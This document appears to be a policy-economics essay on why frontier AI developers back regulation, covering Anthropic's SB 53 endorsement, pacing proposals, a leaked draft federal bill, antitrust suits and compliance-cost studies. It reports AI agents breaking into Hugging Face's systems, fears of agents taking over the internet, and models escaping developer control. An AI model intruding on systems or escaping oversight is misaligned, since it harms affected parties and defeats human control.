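A developer that already pays for safety can gain a great deal from a rule that makes its rivals do the same. Suppose developer A keeps its safety programme while its rival B cuts its own, so that A earns $150 million and B earns $650 million. A rule that makes B restore its programme brings each company's profit to $500 million, although A spends no more than before. The rule raises a rival's costs, but it differs from using regulation to exclude a newcomer, because B loses only an advantage that it gained by putting other people at risk. A's interest coincides with the public's unless A asks for rules that burden B without making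 anyone safer.

A company may worry that a competitor's accident would bring lawsuits and emergency laws against every developer and frighten their customers. It may have this worry even if it has never cut its own safety spending or lost a customer to a careless rival. Nuclear operators, who share an insurance pool, have a similar interest in one another's safety.

The three motives lead companies to ask for different details in a rule. A company looking for relief wants a rule that matches its present practice and covers its closest competitors. One that fears a rival's accident also wants the rule to cover smaller companies if their models could cause a scandal, but it has less interest in harms that nobody would trace to AI. Only concern for the public would lead a company to support a rule that costs it more than it could expect to get back.

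### Anthropic's case for SB 53

Anthropic (2025) made an argument similar to the two-company game when it endorsed California's SB 53. It said that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional".

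Anthropic said that California's SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It already published a framework for managing risks, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and long reports on its models, known as system cards. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Anthropic preferred SB 53's disclosure duties to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the vetoed California bill SB 1047.

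SB 53 placed little extra burden on Anthropic, but it made the company's promises harder to abandon, since California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. That matters when every developer is tempted to cut back on safety later. However, a company that only wanted to stop its rivals from disclosing less than it did would have endorsed the bill as readily as one that feared a catastrophe.

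Anthropic asked for much more in June 2026. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. The framework would give the government power to block a dangerous model. It would also require developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk, pay for at least one independent evaluator to review those reports publicly, and protect their models against theft by foreign states and by their own staff.

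The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. It would apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would bring in well-funded newcomers with almost no revenue, which the state laws exempt from their main duties. Covering them is sensible if the aim is to prevent accidents, because a model's danger does not depend on its sales. An established developer that feared new competitors would also want them covered. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

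Amodei answered such accusations in August, during a public argument with David Sacks and other critics. He wrote on X that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). He also repeated his point about SB 53's exemption and argued that the government testing Anthropic favours would be stricter for the most capable models than for less capable ones, according to a copy of the post in The Code's archive.

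### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wrote that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

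Some signatories were blunter than the letter. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared rapid AI-driven progress to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

Employees' interests can differ from their company's. A chief executive has to raise money and answer to shareholders, who lose if a rival takes the lead. A researcher with scarce skills can find work at that rival, so a slowdown threatens the researcher's career less than the company's position. Employees would also suffer in a catastrophe, and they see evidence of danger earlier than most people.

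They do have a financial stake, however. That month, Guggenheim (2026) noted in *AI & Tech Brief* that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars or even billions. Owning that much stock gives employees a reason to support rules that protect their company's lead. But it also makes more money a weaker motive, because a second $20 million changes a person's life much less than the first.

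The letter was also not fully independent of the companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In its own statement of support, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Both texts asked for the means to slow down later, which commits a company to much less than slowing down now.

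Employees' opinions can change what a company finds profitable. Amodei has described asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He wrote that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterwards. If researchers prefer to work for a developer that supports regulation, supporting it is partly a way to recruit them.

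### Amodei's plan to slow down

In September, Amodei went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun people's ability to control the results. Second, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

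He insisted that the incident was not just one company's failure. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

The essay proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as its employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Such promises are hard to verify when two companies, however careful, cannot observe each other.

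Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and government control over the pace of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic was already using a 14-day version internally, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

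These proposals would constrain Anthropic to very different degrees:

| Proposal | What Anthropic already did | What would change for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published a safety framework and system cards | California could penalise it for breaking its framework |
| Advanced AI Framework | Tested its models and published results | The government could block a model, and fines would rise with global revenue |
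| Embedded evaluators | Volunteered to admit them | It could no longer send them away |
| Speed limit | Ran a 14-day version | It would wait several times longer |

The game predicts the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days. A company will bear a small cost alone and a larger one if its competitors have to bear it too.

Whether the speed limit would hurt Anthropic depends on whom it covers. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a competitor. If both have to wait 90 days, Anthropic keeps its lead. If only the company with the most capable model has to wait, the competitor can close the gap by three months each time. Amodei said in August that Anthropic preferred to slow the very best models without constraining those catching up, and that this would hurt frontier developers' business. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give them time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".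 Both statements can be true if the leading developers would not lose ground to one another but would all lose ground to the companies behind them.

The November essay also took positions that the liability explanation cannot account for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quoted Amodei's view that regulation "should not weaken" existing tort liability and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei also wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agreed with both points but thought Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also thought Anthropic's attempt to lead by example pushed its rivals to race faster.

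*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks called it "regulatory capture". That charge fits the embedded evaluators and audits, which Anthropic had already accepted and its competitors would have to pay for. It fits less well with open-ended liability and leaving states free to legislate, because a company that had captured its regulator would want to keep courts and state legislatures out.

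### The antitrust dispute

The developers could also escape the dilemma by agreeing among themselves to slow down. But section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products closely resembles an agreement to restrict supply, even if its purpose is safety.

The antitrust risk of cooperating on safety depends on what developers agree to do. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (March 2026), Felstead argued that developers feared liability even for collaborating on safety, but that policymakers already had the tools to fix this. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), he wrote that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had suggested. Agreeing on a release date ends competition on speed, while companies that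 share a test for dangerous behaviour can still compete on everything else.

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Lehane confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

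Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. On 15 September he responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October the administration was describing the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360.

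Ferguson had good reason to find the two requests together more worrying than either alone. Competitors that agree to slow down would normally lose customers to newcomers outside the agreement. If regulation also keeps newcomers out, the agreement no longer carries that risk and becomes profitable. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

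But a developer that feared a catastrophe would need the same combination, because an agreement among the leaders achieves little if another company can ignore it. The terms of the exemption would be better evidence of its purpose. A cartel would have little use for a waiver that covered only safety tests, required officials to be present and expired on a set date, but it would benefit greatly from one that let companies settle release dates in private.

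On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. Their class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) said such an agreement could harm paid subscribers. The suit seeks an injunction and triple damages. If, for example, the slowdown made a subscription worth $2 a month less to 10 million people, a year's damages would be $240 million before tripling and $720 million after.

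The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. That inference is weak, since a cautious company would ask about the law whether or not it had agreed to anything. Executives can also endorse the same idea without making an agreement. Lehane's statement that the companies had worked together for weeks probably helps the plaintiffs more, but they would still have to show that the work included a promise to slow down.

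Most antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure developers that want to share safety research, but it would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

A law that set the pace of development would avoid most of this antitrust risk. Each developer would wait because Congress required it to, without promising its competitors anything. The companies could lobby for the law together, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly seeking legislation. Antitrust law therefore gives developers that want a slowdown another reason to ask for regulation.

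### How much does a company's support prove?

A company's support for a rule is evidence that it is concerned about harm only if companies without that concern would be less likely to support the rule. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincerely concerned or purely self-interested. If 95% of sincere developers and 80% of self-interested ones would support a rule that is cheap to follow, the developer's support raises the probability that it is sincere from 50% to only 54%. If 60% of sincere developers and 10% of self-interested ones would support a more expensive rule, support for that rule raises the probability from 50% to 86%.

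Supporting SB 53 seems to have cost Anthropic fairly little. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Amodei's whole pacing plan. It argues that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already performs, and that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent while sitting in Anthropic's offices and hoping for jobs there. Amodei's model for these evaluators is bank supervisors, who are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

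A developer can also support a costly rule at little risk if the rule is unlikely to pass. The June framework went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, so Anthropic could propose penalties tied to its own revenue without much risk of paying them. The draft bill Anthropic gave members of Congress later in the year included a narrower power to block models.

The burdens a company has already accepted are therefore better evidence than its proposals. Anthropic's 14-day wait and embedded evaluators are real but modest burdens, and the company can end both when it likes. Refusing the Pentagon's terms cost it far more, although that dispute was about how the military used its models, not how fast anyone built them.

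OpenAI has accepted some costs too. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause its own model training. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that OpenAI was holding off on its stock market listing in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. A company may postpone a listing for many reasons, and a pause after a serious security failure may be ordinary prudence. Still, both were costly to OpenAI while its rivals were free to carry on, unlike its support for a letter about slowing down at some point in the future.

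## The view that developers back weak rules to avoid stronger ones

Whether a developer should support a law depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a mild law would cost a developer $100 million, a strict one would cost $500 million, and passing the mild law would end any chance of the strict one. If the strict law has a 10% chance of passing, the developer expects to lose $50 million by waiting, so it should oppose the mild law. If the chance rises to 40%, the expected loss rises to $200 million, and the developer should support the mild law even if its opinion of the law hasn't changed.

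If the mild law only cuts the chance of the strict law from 40% to 30%, the developer expects to pay $220 million with the mild law and $200 million without it, so it should go back to opposing both. A company that wants to avoid stronger rules therefore cares as much about which other rules a law blocks as about what the law requires. It should want the law to preempt state laws, and not want it to give an agency the power to tighten the rules later.

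### Acting before voters organise

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this behaviour in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how many precautions to take voluntarily. Voters then decide whether to organise and press for a law. Companies already have lobbyists, but voters have to find one another, raise money and persuade people who would rather leave the work to somebody else. If *B(m)* is what the law would be worth to voters, *B(s)* is what the voluntary precautions are worth to them, and *K* is the cost of organising, voters organise only if

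*B(m) − B(s) > K*

Companies can keep voters at home by taking just enough precautions to make the two sides equal.

Suppose a strict law would be worth $900 million to voters and a campaign for it would cost them $600 million. If companies do nothing, voters gain $300 million by campaigning, so they campaign. If companies take precautions worth $300 million to voters, the law would add only another $600 million, which is no more than the campaign costs. Voters then don't campaign, and are as well off as if they had campaigned and won. The companies are better off too, provided the precautions cost them less than the law would have. The companies would have to offer precautions worth $700 million if the campaign cost only $200 million, and could offer none if it cost more than $900 million.

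The paper tests the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups as a sign of how easily voters could organise. Companies cut their releases more where membership was higher. This fits the model, but companies in those places may also have been responding to customers and employees who object to pollution.

The model assumes that voters know what both the precautions and the law are worth, which is a strong assumption for AI because outsiders see little of developers' testing. It also assumes that companies cannot change the cost of organising, but a preemption clause changes it. Voters who could once have won a stricter law in California or New York would have to win it in Congress. If that raised the cost in the example from $600 million to $800 million, companies would need to offer precautions worth only $100 million, and the public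 would be $200 million worse off. Heading off a law by taking real precautions can therefore leave everyone better off, but heading it off by closing the other routes to a law mainly benefits the companies.

### How companies influence policy

Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked which outcomes in the United States would amount to regulatory capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how they did it. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. These concerns are closer to the view that developers back weak rules to avoid stronger ones than to the fear of rules that shut out start-ups.

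Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials choose to work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned academic capture, in which researchers come to depend on the industry's money. Nine mentioned managing the information that officials need. Seven said officials defer to companies because of their prestige, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

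These figures show how often experts thought of a channel, but not how often it changed a law. The sample of seventeen people was also small, and the study came out before any state had passed a frontier AI law. The study recommended more technical expertise in government and independent funding for AI research, which would make officials less reliant on what companies tell them.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety technology to influence how they are regulated. Some techniques may let a company avoid an existing law. For example, federated learning trains a model on data that never leaves users' devices, so a company can argue that privacy rules on collecting data do not apply. Other practices, such as safety evaluations, may steer new laws towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

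American frontier AI laws closely follow industry practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic and others were already doing. But legislators might copy an existing practice simply because they know companies can manage it. Yew and Judge explain how a safety practice could weaken regulation, whether or not the company adopted it for that purpose.

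In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, made the broader accusation that AI companies were requesting an antitrust exemption, a special AI regulator and preemption of state laws, all to free themselves from law as it normally operates. She gave three reasons why they wanted this. Technology investors had grown used to Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. People who are good at forecasting risks often know little about law. And immunity could be worth trillions of dollars, while "new regulatory regimes are far easier to control than old ones".

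Teachout would strengthen the existing law and add new safety rules to it. She wanted state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to be able to enforce the law, so that they could still act against a company that had captured the federal regulator. She also thought liability has an effect before any accident, because investors avoid products that might bring ruinous lawsuits.

Her point about enforcement is a good reason to be wary of preemption. But she treats AI developers as if they all wanted the same things. Anthropic opposed the Illinois liability shield, and Amodei later wrote that compliance should not protect a developer from lawsuits, so the charge that developers want to escape tort law does not fit him. Investors have also put enormous sums into AI developers while the developers' executives warned of catastrophe, which suggests that the threat of liability deters investors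 less than she expects.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The best test of this view is a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. Congress already had a House bill on the same subject, the FRONTIER Act, which covers audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors had introduced it on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Critics compared the two proposals line by line.

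| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation that brings a model under the law | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Danger that justifies a halt | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | Imminent catastrophic risk, also with a $1 billion threshold for damage |
| Evaluators | Register themselves, with no licence or standards | Commerce Department sets conflict-of-interest rules and licenses those who assess the largest developers |
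| Who can halt a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review |
| State rules displaced | Disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, plus suspension of models over catastrophic risk | Disclosure, auditing and incident reporting |
| Power to write detailed rules | None for evaluators or for what counts as safe | Minimum requirements due within 180 days |

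The harm thresholds are the least unusual part of the draft bill. They come from California's law and cover only dangers that involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that such thresholds were always too high, and that the politics had changed enough since the Hugging Face attack for a company to ask for lower ones.

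The draft's rules on evaluators are much weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that evaluators would check models every 180 days and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Bullock repeated the warning he had given about the Illinois law, that evaluators would compete to be undemanding. The FRONTIER Act shares this weakness, but under it officials could at least revoke a licence.

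To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington and make its own case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and could initially suspend the model for 45 days. It would also have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

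Suppose a 45-day halt would cost a developer and its customers $2 billion, and there is a 5% chance that the model would otherwise do $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the halt is worthwhile. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to weigh the $2 billion, but the list of factors to weigh omits the $5 billion. The judge would hear about the danger anyway, because the government has to prove it, so the omission should matter mostly in close cases. The order of events matters more. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can stop the model and defend the decision later, while under Anthropic's draft the model stays in use until the government has persuaded a judge.

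The two bills treat state laws alike in most respects, and neither would affect state laws on subjects such as child safety. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft preserves state liability law, so victims could still sue for damages after a disaster, but they could not ask a state court to stop the model beforehand. Calvin concluded that it would probably be harder to halt a model than under existing law.

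The lack of rulemaking power fits the theory best. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, and the states no longer could either, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, said that a law that preempts the states should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Anthropic had once agreed, writing in its 2025 endorsement of SB 53 that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed".

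Critics did find some of the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's. Hashim praised those on developers' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. The draft's lower computing threshold would cover more models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), called the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law.

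### Commercial interest or distrust of the White House?

Hashim thought the draft showed Anthropic putting its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. He worried that passing a weak law now would use up Congress's interest and prevent a stronger one later. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Mowshowitz took the danger of government abuse seriously, but thought the limits on halting a model looked like a choice to put business first.

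The timing gives this reading some support. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) notes that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing less than two weeks after the leak. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to reassure investors that officials cannot easily withdraw its product.

Bullock raised another possibility, that Anthropic distrusted how the executive branch might use broad powers. The company had reason to, after its dispute with the Pentagon and the export-control order that took Fable 5 offline. A hostile official could refuse licences to the evaluators Anthropic wanted to hire, or write requirements that only Anthropic would struggle to meet. Distrust could therefore explain what critics disliked most: the court order, the unlicensed evaluators and the missing rulemaking power. Hashim also saw the draft as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious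 executive branch", although he did not think this excused the draft.

Distrust of the White House does not explain the limits on the states. California had not treated Anthropic arbitrarily, and a company that feared the federal government would normally want state legislatures and courts to keep some power. Anthropic could also have kept the FRONTIER Act's suspension procedure, which already protects developers from arbitrary officials, and asked for faster court review.

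It is also unclear how much protection the draft would have given. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, the administration could have issued the Fable 5 order even if Anthropic's bill had been law.

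Both motives probably influenced the draft. Fear of arbitrary power is a plausible reason for requiring a judge's approval, while the preemption clause looks more like an ordinary industry request.

### Anthropic's defence

Cimino replied to the critics within days of the leak. He said the draft put Anthropic's June framework into legislative language because congressional offices had asked what it would look like as a bill, and that it left out some things the company wanted. He said courts should apply a meaningful standard to guard against abuse of the power to halt models, but not one so high that officials never used the power. He compared this power with the emergency powers in workplace safety law. Mowshowitz answered that under that law a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has been told, and that an AI disaster might be impossible to undo.

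Cimino conceded most on preemption. He called the draft's language "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds. He said the draft included preemption because some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law without it. That may be true, but the draft did not meet Anthropic's condition for preemption, a federal law at least as strong as its June framework. Under the framework, a significant risk was enough to block a model, but the draft also required the risk to be imminent.

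Amodei gave his account on 7 December, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders said sensible things about legislation but that people now had to judge the company by its actions. Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes by his team, which had made the text look like a complete bill and had written the preemption clause too broadly. The Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) that he also said he had never read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that he said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

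The document partly supports him. Its findings section is empty, it has three alternative titles, and its penalty amounts are blank or in brackets. But according to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic spokesperson had told Politico in October that the bill represented the framework's proposals and that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". That is hard to reconcile with the later claim that the text was never a serious proposal. Even a rough draft can influence a law, because offices with few technical staff may build on whatever text they have. Mowshowitz argued that a company that wants a strong law would normally open with a strong proposal, since Congress is likely to weaken whatever it receives.

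### What would count against this view

A developer that supports rules only to avoid stronger ones will never support a rule stricter than the one it otherwise expects to face. Evidence that a developer supported a stricter rule with a real chance of passing would count against this explanation.

This view is hard to test because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without a developer's support. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in Illinois a few weeks after supporting SB 3444, a less strict bill. That looks like evidence against this view if Illinois would otherwise have passed nothing. But if OpenAI expected SB 315 to pass anyway, it gave up very little by endorsing it and gained some credibility for its campaign to preempt state laws.

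The evidence in Anthropic's favour is better at the state level. Amodei said in his December post that after SB 53 became law, the company pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. If those states were otherwise unlikely to regulate frontier models, Anthropic was asking for more regulation than it would have faced by staying silent. This is Amodei's own account, and none of the five states has yet enacted such a law. Still, a company that only wanted to head off strict state laws would have no reason to start campaigns for them.

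The federal draft, by contrast, fits the theory. The FRONTIER Act was already before Congress when Anthropic circulated a text that was weaker on evaluators, halting models and rulemaking. The timing is somewhat harder to explain. After the incidents and resignations of the summer, voters could organise more easily than before, so a company trying to satisfy them should have offered more than it did in June. Anthropic may have misjudged how quickly opinion was moving, or written the draft mainly with the White House in mind. Its promised revision will be a better test, particularly if Anthropic accepts licensed evaluators and an agency that can tighten the rules. The FRONTIER Act already contains both provisions, and a company trying to prevent stronger regulation would most want to remove them.

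## Do compliance costs keep competitors out of frontier AI?

A safety law keeps competitors out only if the cost of complying is large relative to a frontier developer's other costs, and proportionally higher for a newcomer than for an established company. Frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition, but economists have studied who bears the cost of older regulations.

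### Evidence from other regulation

The broadest study, *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), covers almost the whole American economy. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic used a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 that records the jobs at each one. They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then calculated the share of each firm's wages spent on compliance. The average was 1.34% on their strictest definition and 3.33% on their broadest, which includes tax work.

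Mid-sized firms had the highest compliance costs as a share of wages. At firms with about 500 employees, that share was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The smallest firms spend less partly because they are exempt from some rules, while the largest save money by giving the work to specialists.

The gap is small in absolute terms. If the largest firms spend 1.3% of their wage bill on compliance, mid-sized firms spend about 1.5%, and few companies would fail over the difference. But the study leaves out companies that never started. It also doesn't separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which is most likely to put off a newcomer.

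Two other studies examine a single law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. Within a week of that date, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, mainly because sites kept Google and Facebook and dropped smaller companies. By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared in the vendor market as a whole, but the advertising part was still 6.3% more concentrated.

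The small vendors lost business because websites dropped them, regardless of the vendors' own compliance costs. A website that feared fines over its vendors' handling of data had a reason to prefer large, well-known ones. The frontier AI laws put duties on developers, so a bank that buys access to a model has less reason to avoid small suppliers. It might still prefer a developer with an audit report to a small one that the law exempts from audits. The results after the first few weeks are less certain, because the GDPR applied so widely that Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020.

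The GDPR seems to have hurt mobile apps much more. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as sharply, so the missing apps were not all trivial. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

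Janßen and colleagues also struggled to find apps that the law did not affect, so other changes in the market may explain part of the fall. A fall this large is unlikely to be all coincidence, but we can probably learn little from it about frontier AI. The GDPR covered any company that handled Europeans' personal data, whatever its size, and it limited how apps could earn money from advertising. A few thousand dollars of legal advice may be enough to make someone who builds an app in the evenings give it up, but it will not deter a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

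### What the AI rules cost

The fiscal analysis for the California Legislature lists what SB 53 would cost the state, such as the cost of enforcing its whistleblower protections. The nearest guide to what developers pay is an estimate for New York's similar RAISE Act by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading AI models to read the bill and estimate how many hours of work it would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $300 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $840,000. Asking chatbots is a weak method, and the bill they read was stricter than the final law and included outside audits. The estimates also leave out the computing power for tests and the fees that, according to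 the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers will pay to fund the office enforcing the law.

Official estimates of compliance costs may also be unreliable. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter. It expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that industry groups called this figure much too low. One critic, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year for each company, which is still a small sum for a frontier developer.

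Outside audits probably cost more than paperwork, but how much more depends on how thorough they have to be, which nobody has settled. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. An audit on that scale would be cheap but would miss a great deal.

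Goyal and colleagues simulated audits and found that extra data and computing power helped auditors measure bias more than access to a model's inner workings did, but that access mattered most for detecting whether a developer had tampered with the model's answers. Auditors with little access can sometimes make up for it with more data and computing power, so a secretive developer may have to pay more for an audit.

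The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that EU duties on general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model, with the lowest share for the largest models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it put the cost at about €644,000 for internal evaluations, €410,000 for external ones, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total is about €1.4 million, compared with an investment of about €2 billion.

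The Future Society was recommending stricter rules, so it had an incentive to find that compliance was cheap. It estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft, which it considered the most demanding version under negotiation, and the final Act differs from that draft. The estimate also covered only work beyond the safety testing that leading developers already did. A newcomer without a testing team would have to pay for that testing as well.

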